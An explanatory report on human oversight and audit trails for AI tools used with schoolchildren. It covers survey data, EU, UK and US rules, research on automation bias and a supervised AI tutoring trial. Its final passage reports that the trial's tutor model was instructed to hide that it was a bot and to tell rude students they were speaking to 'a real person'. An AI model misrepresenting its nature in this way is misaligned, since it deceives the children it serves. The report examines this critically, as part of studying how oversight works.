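# Human oversight and audit trails for AI tools used with children in schools

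## Which AI tools do schools use with children, and what do oversight and audit trail mean?

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to tutor students, draft lesson plans and feedback, suggest marks, predict who will need help and watch for signs of danger. Vendors, the companies that supply these tools, tend to answer worries about them by promising that a person stays in charge and that the system keeps records. Education officials often repeat both promises, which are usually called human oversight and the audit trail. Human oversight is a named person's ability to understand, question, change or stop what an AI tool does, with the time and authority to do so. A teacher with thirty seconds for each piece of work does not have oversight in this sense. An audit trail is a set of linked records complete enough for someone else to reconstruct an event, including what people decided, so a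 list of log-in times is not enough.

### Four kinds of tool

Student-facing tools are those that children use directly. Many of the newer ones are tutors or chatbots that run on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and write a new reply to whatever the student types. The Los Angeles school district contracted with a start-up for a chatbot, and the start-up later misused student data and put sensitive information at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a policy memo on how American states should buy such software.

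A teacher-facing tool is one that only staff use, though its output may still reach or affect the child. The most common use is lesson preparation. Gallup polling described in Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* found that 37% of US teachers used AI for this at least monthly in the 2024–25 school year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, found that 45% of teachers had used AI grading tools. It also found that 57% of licensed special education teachers had used AI to help with the formal plans that set out a disabled student's support.

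Scoring and prediction systems assign a student a number or category, such as a test score or a risk of dropping out. In the same survey, 61% of teachers said their school used student data to predict outcomes such as dropping out or readiness for college, and 20% said their school or district used it to predict which students were more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. The question covered data and technology in general, so some of these systems are probably simple statistics with a cut-off, which few people would call AI. This makes little difference to the student, because an adult receives a prediction and may act on it either way.

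Monitoring software tracks what students search for, write and look at on their computers. In American secondary schools, 89% of teachers told Laird and colleagues that their school used it. Of those teachers, 39% said the monitoring continued outside school hours and 29% said it extended to students' own devices. Threat-detection systems monitor the school building with cameras or scanners, and 36% of teachers reported a weapons detection system. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that an AI-enabled security camera in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

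### How many students and teachers use AI

Estimates of students' AI use vary with the question asked. Laird and colleagues surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) in the summer of 2025 and found that 86% had used AI for some purpose and 50% had used it for school. A few months later, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of US teenagers used it for schoolwork, as reported by Angelo (2026) in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*. The research organisation RAND found a faster rise in use for homework, from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). RAND's panel includes college students, but their use hardly changed, and most of the rise came from younger respondents.

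School rules have lagged behind. Only about one in three middle and high school students in the RAND survey knew of a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, K-12 Dive reported. *Survey*, a November 2026 EdSurge article by Rubin, reports that a few districts, including New York City and Los Angeles, have since restricted students' use of AI.

The headline figures for teachers' use of AI are further apart, at 85% in Laird and colleagues' survey and six in ten in Gallup's. The two are hard to reconcile exactly, but Laird and colleagues surveyed only grades 6 to 12 and counted anyone who had used AI in class in at least one of a list of ways. Gallup's figure for weekly use, 32%, is probably the better guide to how many teachers use AI regularly. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that Education Week's research centre recorded 34% of teachers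 using AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and that educators' use held steady over the following year.

The share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% in early 2026, according to Education Week surveys listed in aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of 360 studies. The atlas advises relying on these figures only for the direction of the trend, because Education Week published no sampling details. What the training covers matters more for oversight, and few teachers had learned how to oversee AI. In mid-2025, 48% of teachers told Laird and colleagues that they had received some training from their school or district, but only 17% had covered how to monitor and check AI systems, for example by reviewing grades that the AI had assigned. Only 11% had learned what to do if a student's AI use seemed to be harming the student's well-being.

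Written rules are even less common. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers from February and March 2026, in which 18% had received formal guidance on AI from administrators. The survey also found that 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback, and 69% had received none on using it for one-to-one tutoring.

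These figures are all American. Microsoft commissioned a 2026 survey of educators in six countries, including the United Kingdom, and 53% of them lacked formal AI training. But aiEDU notes that Microsoft did not publish sample sizes for each country, so we cannot get a British figure from the survey.

### Why children in school are a special case

A student whose teacher sets homework on an AI platform generally can't avoid the platform without refusing the homework, whereas an adult who dislikes a chatbot can close the account. Laird and colleagues found that 72% of the parents they surveyed thought parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before anyone uses them, but only 43% of teachers agreed. Sometimes nobody at the school chose to adopt the AI, since 24% of teachers said it had been added automatically to a tool they were already using.

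Students also cannot negotiate the terms, because the district or school signs the contract. Many districts lack the capacity to evaluate a vendor's claims or to negotiate protection against bias and privacy breaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) class everyone under 18 as an "at-risk user", partly because young people have less power than whoever designs and controls the technology. They argue that young people's stage of development and the institutions around them widen this gap and increase their exposure to harm.

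The school also owes its students a duty of care, whose legal terms differ from country to country. Because of this duty, a teenager who confides in the AI maths tutor her school assigned has arguably told the school, even if nobody there reads the record. If she had used a chatbot on her own phone, she would have told the company that runs it instead.

### An invented case

Tess is 13, and her school requires her whole year group to do maths homework on an AI platform. One Tuesday at 7.40 in the evening, halfway through a worksheet on fractions, she types that she can't concentrate because of the shouting downstairs and that she is scared of her mother's boyfriend. The AI tutor replies within seconds. She finishes the worksheet and submits it. The platform then suggests a mark of 11 out of 20 for her teacher to see in the morning.

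Tess is fictional, but the details of her case are common. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* that nearly three-quarters of American children have used a chatbot by the age of 13, and that most say they use them for homework help and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Of the students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% told Laird and colleagues that they did so on a device or program from their school.

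An adult should look at both the mark and the message. The mark can wait until morning, and the teacher can easily correct it. But the tutor has already answered the message, which may be an emergency or a passing remark, and nobody can tell which without asking the student.

### Who can see and change what

Five parties stand between the underlying technology and Tess's kitchen table. The arrangements vary by contract, but the usual pattern runs as follows.

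The model developer trains the language model and can change how it behaves in every product that uses it. The developer handles the text of the conversation but normally does not know who Tess is. Under zero data retention, it does not store prompts and responses after the session ends. This protects Tess's privacy, but it also means the developer has no record to check if someone later asks what the model wrote.

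The vendor builds the maths platform on top of that model. Its staff write the standing instructions for the model to behave like a tutor, decide which messages should trigger a warning, choose what to store, and design the teacher's screen. The vendor sees more of the running system than any other party, and it can change most of what a school thinks of as "the AI".

The district or school chooses the product, signs the contract and picks from the settings the vendor offers. It also decides who receives warnings and whether anyone is on duty in the evening. Before any student logs in, it can carry out an impact assessment, which is a documented analysis of the risks to people. In Europe and the UK, this is often a Data Protection Impact Assessment. Once the platform is in use, the school sees what the dashboard displays and any other information the contract entitles it to request.

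Tess's teacher sees the suggested mark and perhaps a transcript. She can change the mark, talk to Tess, or stop using the platform in her own lessons if the school allows it. She cannot adjust the model or the warning system.

Tess sees the tutor's replies and, eventually, her mark, but her family may see less. In the American survey, only half of parents said their child's school monitored students' online activity, compared with 87% of students. Parents can complain or ask for records, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

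The people who know Tess best therefore have the least control over the AI tools she uses. Her teacher may have noticed that she has been tired for weeks, but controls only one mark. The developer, who has never heard of Tess, could change how the AI tutor answers every frightened child in the country.

### Three forms of oversight

Approval before release means that nothing the AI produces takes effect until a person accepts it. Tess's 11 out of 20 stays a suggestion until her teacher confirms or changes it. *Making AI work for schools*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends this "human-in-the-loop" arrangement for each critical step, including issuing a grade and flagging a student as at risk. Reviewing every item takes time, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make approval a formality.

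In review after the fact, a person checks all or a sample of the outputs once they have taken effect. A head of department might read twenty of the week's tutoring conversations on a Friday. For a live AI tutor, this is almost the only way to check ordinary replies, because no teacher can approve every sentence before a child reads it. Brookings treats this kind of review as a separate safeguard from approval, one that needs both an audit trail and someone with the authority to overturn what the software did.

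The third form is alert and escalation, in which software flags an event and passes it to a person, who must decide what to do. If the platform flags Tess's message as worrying, it notifies the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection (in England, the Designated Safeguarding Lead). This means nobody has to read thousands of harmless exchanges. The weakness is that the safeguarding lead sees only what the software flags. If it misses Tess's message, the lead gets no alert, just as if no worrying message had been sent.

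### Records and checks

Five further terms describe the evidence that oversight leaves behind and the ways of testing it. Sales material and policy documents often blur them.

| Term | Meaning | Example from Tess's case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The raw, time-stamped record of what users and the system did | 19:40, Tess's account sends a message; 19:40, the tutor replies; 19:41, the platform sends an alert |
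| Audit trail | Linked records complete enough for someone else to reconstruct an event, including what people decided | The message, the reply and the alert, together with who opened the alert, when, what they decided and why |
| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor has tested | An examiner draws fifty of the year's alerts and checks whether staff answered each one within the time the school's policy allows |
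| Attestation | A vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement | The vendor signs a form declaring that its tutor detects signs of abuse |
| Verification | A test by someone other than the vendor of whether a stated safeguard works in practice | A tester types fifty messages like Tess's into the tutor and counts the alerts |

The first two are easy to confuse because software produces an activity log automatically. It does not produce the rest of an audit trail. If the safeguarding lead phones Tess's mother on Wednesday morning, or decides not to, the record includes this only if the lead writes it down and someone links the note to the alert.

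Attestation and verification of the same safeguard can differ greatly in value. Verification is rare, at least in the research literature. For most of the risks that Saha and colleagues catalogued, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured a component's technical performance, not whether it protected children from harm.

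## What do laws and official standards require?

The most detailed binding rules are European, and most of them do not apply yet. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by purpose and sets the most demanding requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The UK has no equivalent act and relies on data protection law, which covers decisions that software makes about people. England also has product standards, but nobody enforces them. In the United States, federal law protects student records but does not mention AI. States have started to address AI, mostly by issuing guidance or telling districts to write their own policies.

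### Which school tools the EU treats as high-risk

Four uses of AI in education are high-risk under the Act: deciding admissions or assigning students to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a student should receive, and watching for prohibited behaviour during tests. A product is high-risk if its vendor intends it for one of these uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot avoid this classification for a grading tool just by requiring a teacher to approve each grade, because human review does not change the tool's purpose.

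The Act exempts tools that do only minor work, such as averaging grades teachers have already given or checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most software that scores individual students probably does not qualify.

An ordinary homework chatbot may fall outside the class. The Commission's draft counts only summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, as evaluating learning outcomes. It excludes formative assessment, which gives students feedback while they are still learning. That leaves out tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises, and dashboards that show teachers their students' progress.

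Whether Tess's maths platform falls inside the class depends on how her mark is used. The platform is outside if her 11 out of 20 only shows her which fractions to revise, but probably inside if her teacher uses the mark when deciding her end-of-term grade. The European Commission gives a very similar example, a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports contain grades that the teacher later uses.

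The draft's exclusion of adaptive systems may not last. The Act's wording, reproduced in a Media & Learning presentation (2026), covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor that marks each answer and then picks the next exercise seems to do that. The draft itself lists automatic steering among the purposes of evaluation, three paragraphs before it excludes adaptive systems. On its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

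A school can also change a tool's risk class by changing how it uses the tool. Under Article 25, a school that uses a feedback-only tool to set final grades becomes the tool's "provider", the Act's word for whoever supplies a system, and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must normally help by handing over technical documentation and explaining known faults. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, keeps an exception for vendors that have clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. If a vendor's terms of service include this restriction, the school could therefore have to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's documentation.

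Most monitoring tools fall outside the high-risk rules. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* treat exam proctoring software as high-risk, but not plagiarism checkers or systems that watch corridors and cafeterias for bullying, unless these also identify people biometrically at a distance. None of the examples covers software that scans students' messages for signs of abuse or self-harm, but the same reasoning would exclude it because it does not watch for cheating in a test. The high-risk rules are therefore more likely to apply to the software that marks Tess's work than to the software that scans her messages.

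### What a high-risk tool needs

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the "deployer", here the school or education authority that uses the system.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that others can trace risks and monitor how it runs. Under Articles 19 and 26, the vendor and the school must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A school that kept logs for only six months could delete those from an October test in April, before the summer report. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including who verified each result, but not for those of education tools. A grading tool could probably comply by keeping an activity log that falls well short of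 an audit trail, with no record of which teacher confirmed a grade or why.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. A vendor could meet this requirement with a warning on the marking screen and clear instructions, without showing that teachers who read the warning catch more errors.

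Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The article does not mention time for this work, although "support" arguably includes it. The school must also monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, suspend use and tell the vendor. It must inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

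Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. Article 27 requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Digital Omnibus allows them to reuse parts of a Data Protection Impact Assessment for this and instructs the EU's AI Office to provide a template questionnaire. Reuse saves work, but a school that copies an old data protection form may overlook harms that have little to do with privacy, such as a wrong grade.

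Vendors of AI systems for education assess the conformity of their own products before selling them. The European Union's Omnibus notes that, among the listed uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later and impose fines, but a school buying a new grading tool relies on the vendor's attestation.

### When the EU rules start

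The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for education systems to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It did not amend the articles on logging and human oversight.

If a vendor put a system on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A grading tool that a state school buys today could therefore run for more than three years without these duties, and one made only for private schools could run indefinitely if its design stayed the same. Vendors often replace the language model underneath a product, which could end the exemption if the authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

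Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, software that uses a webcam to estimate whether a student is bored is illegal in an EU classroom. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover an AI tutor that detects distress in the text a student types.

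Schools and vendors must also take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, whatever the tool's risk class. The Omnibus weakened this duty from the original Act, which required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this requirement.

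### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). They apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are "solely" automated, which the law defines as having no meaningful human involvement.

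The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists awarding grades and personalised learning among the uses of automated decision-making (ADM) that may significantly affect someone. The ICO adds that a decision with little effect on most people can matter more to children. A single worksheet mark probably still wouldn't have a significant effect, but software that moved Tess into a lower maths set because of a term's marks might well have one.

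For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant information behind the decision.

The reviewer should assess every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The review has to happen before the school applies the decision, and the school should keep a record of how the reviewer took part. A teacher who clicks "accept all" on thirty suggested marks would almost certainly fail to meet this standard, even with full authority to change them.

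A decision that fails the test can still be lawful. An organisation may let software decide alone if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Some restrictions apply, including tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health information. Within those limits, a UK school can either have a person carry out a real check beforehand or provide these safeguards afterwards.

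This gives organisations a reason to claim that a human was involved even when the involvement was minimal, because the safeguards then no longer apply. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that the scope was so narrow that someone could avoid the rules by pressing a button while the software made all the meaningful decisions. If the ICO's reading of the law is correct, EPIC's claim is not quite right.

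The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats a decision as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps the output, so the safeguards still apply. But EPIC's worry holds in practice, because a family sees only the grade and cannot tell whether someone reviewed it carefully or just clicked to approve it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the test for meaningful involvement inconsistently.

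The test fits Tess's message less well. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that is reached by analysis and may influence what happens next. A filter that classes her message as harmless arguably makes a serious decision about her with no human involved. None of the ICO's examples covers such a case.

The guidance may also change in its final version, which *AI and recruitment*, a briefing by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected later in 2026. A statutory code will follow. The ICO has had a legal duty since 12 May to prepare one that covers children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* reports that a separate code on children's information in education is planned.

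### Federal and state rules in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking, to request corrections, and generally to decide whether the school may disclose the records to others. It contains no rule on AI and does not require anyone to review a machine's output or log what software does.

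FERPA requires schools to record which outsiders they share student records with, but this duty rarely applies to AI vendors. Most vendors receive data under an exception for "school officials", and the regulations don't require schools to record those disclosures. The exception covers contractors who do work that school staff would otherwise do, under the school's direct control. The Department of Education enforces FERPA and can ultimately withhold funding, but families cannot sue under it.

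The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services that collect personal information from children under 13, so it would not cover Tess. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a written data retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent before disclosing the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the Commission does not regard training AI as integral. The rule does not require human oversight. Its provisions on records are mainly meant to stop companies from keeping too much data for too long, which works against keeping an audit trail.

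States address oversight in more detail, though often only as advice. Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises schools to have a person review everything an AI tool generates, especially for grading, placement and discipline, and adds that "Human judgement should always be the final step in the decision-making process." Schools can do this for grades, but not for an AI tutor's live replies. The guidance also calls for transparent documentation of when and why schools use AI, but doesn't specify a log.

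A 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards to adopt a policy on how students and staff use AI, and Ohio's 2025 budget law gave districts until 1 July 2026 to do the same. Both laws leave most of the content to local boards, so a district can comply with a policy that deals mainly with cheating and barely covers who checks the software.

### England's product safety standards

England has the most specific expectations for student-facing tools, in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025). The department published these product safety standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026. The standards often use the word "must", but they are non-statutory guidance, written mainly for vendors. When a safeguard depends on the company that built the underlying model, the vendor dealing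 with the school is still responsible for making sure it is in place.

Under the standards, the vendor should have required Tess's school to enter its safeguarding lead's contact details, and should have confirmed them, before the school could switch the platform on. The platform should record what Tess types and what the tutor replies. It should recognise her message as a possible safeguarding disclosure, respond in supportive language that directs her to human help, and alert the safeguarding lead within an agreed timescale. The standards list teachers, family, peers and crisis services as sources of help, but directing Tess to her family would be poor advice because she is frightened of someone at home.

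The department also wants products to look for patterns that suggest distress, including sudden spikes in night-time use, phrases such as "no one will help" and repeated refusal to end a session. Staff should receive reports that non-experts can understand, showing attempts to reach prohibited content, how long each student used the product and how often students asked it to do their thinking for them. Reports on emotional engagement should describe the kind of information a student shared without revealing the content.

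Under the standards, the product should first suggest breaks and then enforce a hard time limit that the student cannot bypass, ending the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers may override the limit, but the product should record their reason. The standards do not call for a reason to be recorded for any other staff decision. They also do not require the safeguarding lead to record what he or she did about an alert, or anyone to be on duty when an alert arrives in the evening.

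Vendors should also publish records of expert oversight and a child-development impact plan. The plan sets out how they expect the product to affect children, how they will measure those effects and when they will review them. Experts such as psychologists, educators and child safety specialists advise on the design and monitor the product's effects. Their work could improve the tutor's replies for every student, but it doesn't give anyone control over what happens to an individual student.

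The standards are much less demanding for teacher-facing tools. Their section on monitoring and logging applies to student-facing products, so a marking tool that only staff use is not expected to record its suggestions. The standards also do not require a teacher to approve marks, and they set no retention period for any of the records.

No official body checks whether products comply with the standards. In *Primary Education*, education minister Bailey (2026) told Parliament in April that the department was encouraging companies to meet them and considering whether to consult on a certification scheme. Regulators enforce some of the laws that the standards refer to, such as the ICO for data protection and Ofcom for online safety, but they enforce those laws rather than the standards. For everything else, a school has to rely on the vendor's claims or test the product itself.

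| Regime | Binding force | Oversight duty | Logging duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Binding from 2 December 2027, later for many existing systems | Trained people with authority to override or stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The vendor before sale, national authorities afterwards |
| UK GDPR, automated decisions | Binding since 5 February 2026 | Meaningful involvement beforehand, or safeguards including human intervention afterwards | No specific log; draft guidance advises recording how a person took part | ICO |
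| FERPA | Binding on federally funded schools | None | Record of disclosures, but not of those to school officials | US Department of Education |
| COPPA rule | Binding on services that collect data from under-13s | None | None; limits how long companies keep data | Federal Trade Commission |
| Pennsylvania guidance | Advisory | Human review of all AI output | General documentation, no specified log | No designated body |
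| Ohio and Tennessee laws | Binding duty to adopt a policy | Left largely to local boards | Left largely to local boards | Mainly the district itself |
| England's product safety standards | Non-statutory | Alerts to a confirmed safeguarding contact; teacher control of time limits | Prompts, responses, usage and reasons for overriding time limits | No designated body |

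## What does a human check need in order to work?

Most rules on human oversight assume that a trained person with authority over a machine will notice when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) checked this assumption by comparing 41 laws, bills and official documents with research on how people use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some told officials to use their own discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works.

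People often defer to software when they shouldn't. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When people overrule software, they often make things worse. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how the software reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the software's output.

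Green adds that a rule requiring oversight can itself cause harm. It makes a weak tool look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts blame for mistakes from the managers who chose the tool to the frontline worker who accepted its output.

Little of this evidence comes from classrooms, and it predates today's chatbots. Teachers may do better than judges because a teacher can work through a fractions question to check the mark, while a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also mentions an exception in work close to that of schools, where child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

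*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation to see what needs changing, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation must assign the task explicitly and should judge the oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. In a school, this means the person checking needs information, competence, time, authority and clear responsibility.

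### What the person checking needs

Tess's teacher needs the worksheet and the mark scheme to check her mark of 11 out of 20. To check on Tess herself, someone needs to see the sentence she typed. A transcript contains it, but *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) treats full transcripts as unworkable because teachers cannot realistically read them for many students, and students may ask fewer candid questions if they feel watched. The project began with design sessions with four instructors and two students.

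AI can summarise the conversations instead. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington State. The teachers rated over 140 summaries and found about two thirds fully accurate and a similar share complete. The AI had difficulty representing students who were frustrated with it. A related feature tended to describe curious students who had been testing the chatbot as less engaged and in need of academic support. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the product, so these results probably don't understate its quality. A summary of Tess's evening that covered the fractions but left out one sentence would look complete to her teacher.

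The skills a checker needs depend on what they are checking. A maths teacher can judge a fractions mark, but Tess's message needs someone trained in child protection. Writing for Oak National Academy, a curriculum body in England, Urquhart (2026) warns in *Choosing AI for your school?* that non-specialists and early-career teachers may not notice errors in AI lesson plans. These teachers may also benefit most from such plans.

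Training can help if it includes practice on real mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training become better at spotting them later. Few teachers are likely to have had this practice, since most of those in the 2025 American survey had no training in checking AI.

Time is harder to provide, because schools usually buy AI to save it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent because proper checking means redoing the work the tool was supposed to take over. This is roughly true of essay feedback, since a teacher who hasn't read the essay can't tell whether the feedback fits it. It is less true of a quiz or a letter to parents, which takes longer to write than to check. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026)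 recommends that education departments count the time teachers spend checking and revising AI output as part of their workload. Otherwise, checking takes time away from lesson preparation and rest.

A human check needs sustained attention as well as time. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods because their attention fades. A teacher who watches a dashboard of thirty mostly uneventful conversations for an hour is likely to miss the one that goes wrong, even with nothing else to do.

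A human check needs someone with the authority to affect the result. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as authority, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. In a school, this could be a "report this reply" button that sends reports to an inbox nobody reads. Tess's teacher has no authority over the model, which is acceptable as long as someone else can act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight: one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns and has the system redesigned, and a third enforces laws and contracts. For Tess's platform, these would usually be her teacher, the vendor and the district. If her teacher notices that the tutor keeps giving away answers, she needs a way to tell the vendor and get a reply.

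Responsibility should follow from the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power to prevent it, know enough to do so and are in control of their own actions. If a school names a teacher as the "human in the loop" for 1,500 messages a lesson, the teacher does not meet these conditions, so the school can blame the teacher but has not made them responsible in this sense. Naming two people can also cause problems. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

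Accountability can discourage people from correcting mistakes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if staff have to file a report each time they override a system, some will let bad outputs stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, so that accepting the machine's answer is no longer the easier option. That would be tedious for thirty worksheets, but it seems reasonable for a decision to move a student to a lower set.

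### A tutor who approves every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the best-documented school test of human approval before release. The randomised trial ran on Eedi, an online maths platform, in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching.

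Students received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The platform randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform randomly assigned a human tutor either to chat alone or to supervise LearnLM. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything.

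The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, met the five conditions unusually well. They could see the conversation, knew the maths and could change every word. They took responsibility for each message as if they had written it, and each handled only a few students at a time.

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts, and the tutors accepted 2,691 (74.4%) without change. Including drafts where they changed only one or two characters, nearly always in an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. The tutors were clearly reading the drafts, because they changed the other 926, and half of those changes altered at least 59 characters. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, since inattentive tutors would also accept most drafts.

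The most common reason for an edit was pace, at 44.3%. LearnLM tended to ask students who already had the right answer to explain it, and tutors edited those messages to let them move on. A further 33.6% of edits clarified the facts or context, and 19.5% adjusted the tone. Green argues that if software needs frequent overrides, its makers should fix it, and the edits for pace seem to call for a better prompt. A person may still be needed to decide whether a particular student is bored or still confused.

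After the trial, the tutors reviewed the drafts and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the LearnLM Team reports as 0.1% of all the drafts. However, the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, and the error rate among those was about 0.5%. The review could not find errors that tutors had missed during the trial, because those would be among the 2,691 drafts they had accepted.

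In one of the five errors, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Because the tutor changed only one character, this counts as a minimal edit, and the draft is included in the 76.4%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the human agreed with the machine, to look for rubber-stamping. A second reader could have done this with a few hundred accepted drafts.

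The finding of no harmful content is stronger than the figure for factual errors, because a qualified teacher would be unlikely to approve an obviously harmful message. But even if the tutors caught every harmful message among the 3,617, the true rate could still be above zero. The statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases examined, gives an upper limit of about one message in 1,200, with 95% confidence. At that limit, a school where 1,000 students each received eight messages a week would have six or seven harmful messages a week. The true limit is probably higher, because messages from the same conversation are not independent.

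The audit also looked at what the model wrote in maths conversations, so it did not test how the model would answer a student like Tess. The model was instructed to be friendly to students who went off topic, acknowledge their concerns and try to bring them back to the task. A draft that followed these instructions might have offered Tess some sympathy and then another fractions question. But the supervising tutor would have seen her message, and could have replaced the draft and told someone.

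The instructions also told LearnLM not to let students know that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to "a real person". That claim was partly true, because the students had learned during the consent process that their tutors might use AI and a human tutor approved every message, but it would be false without the tutor.

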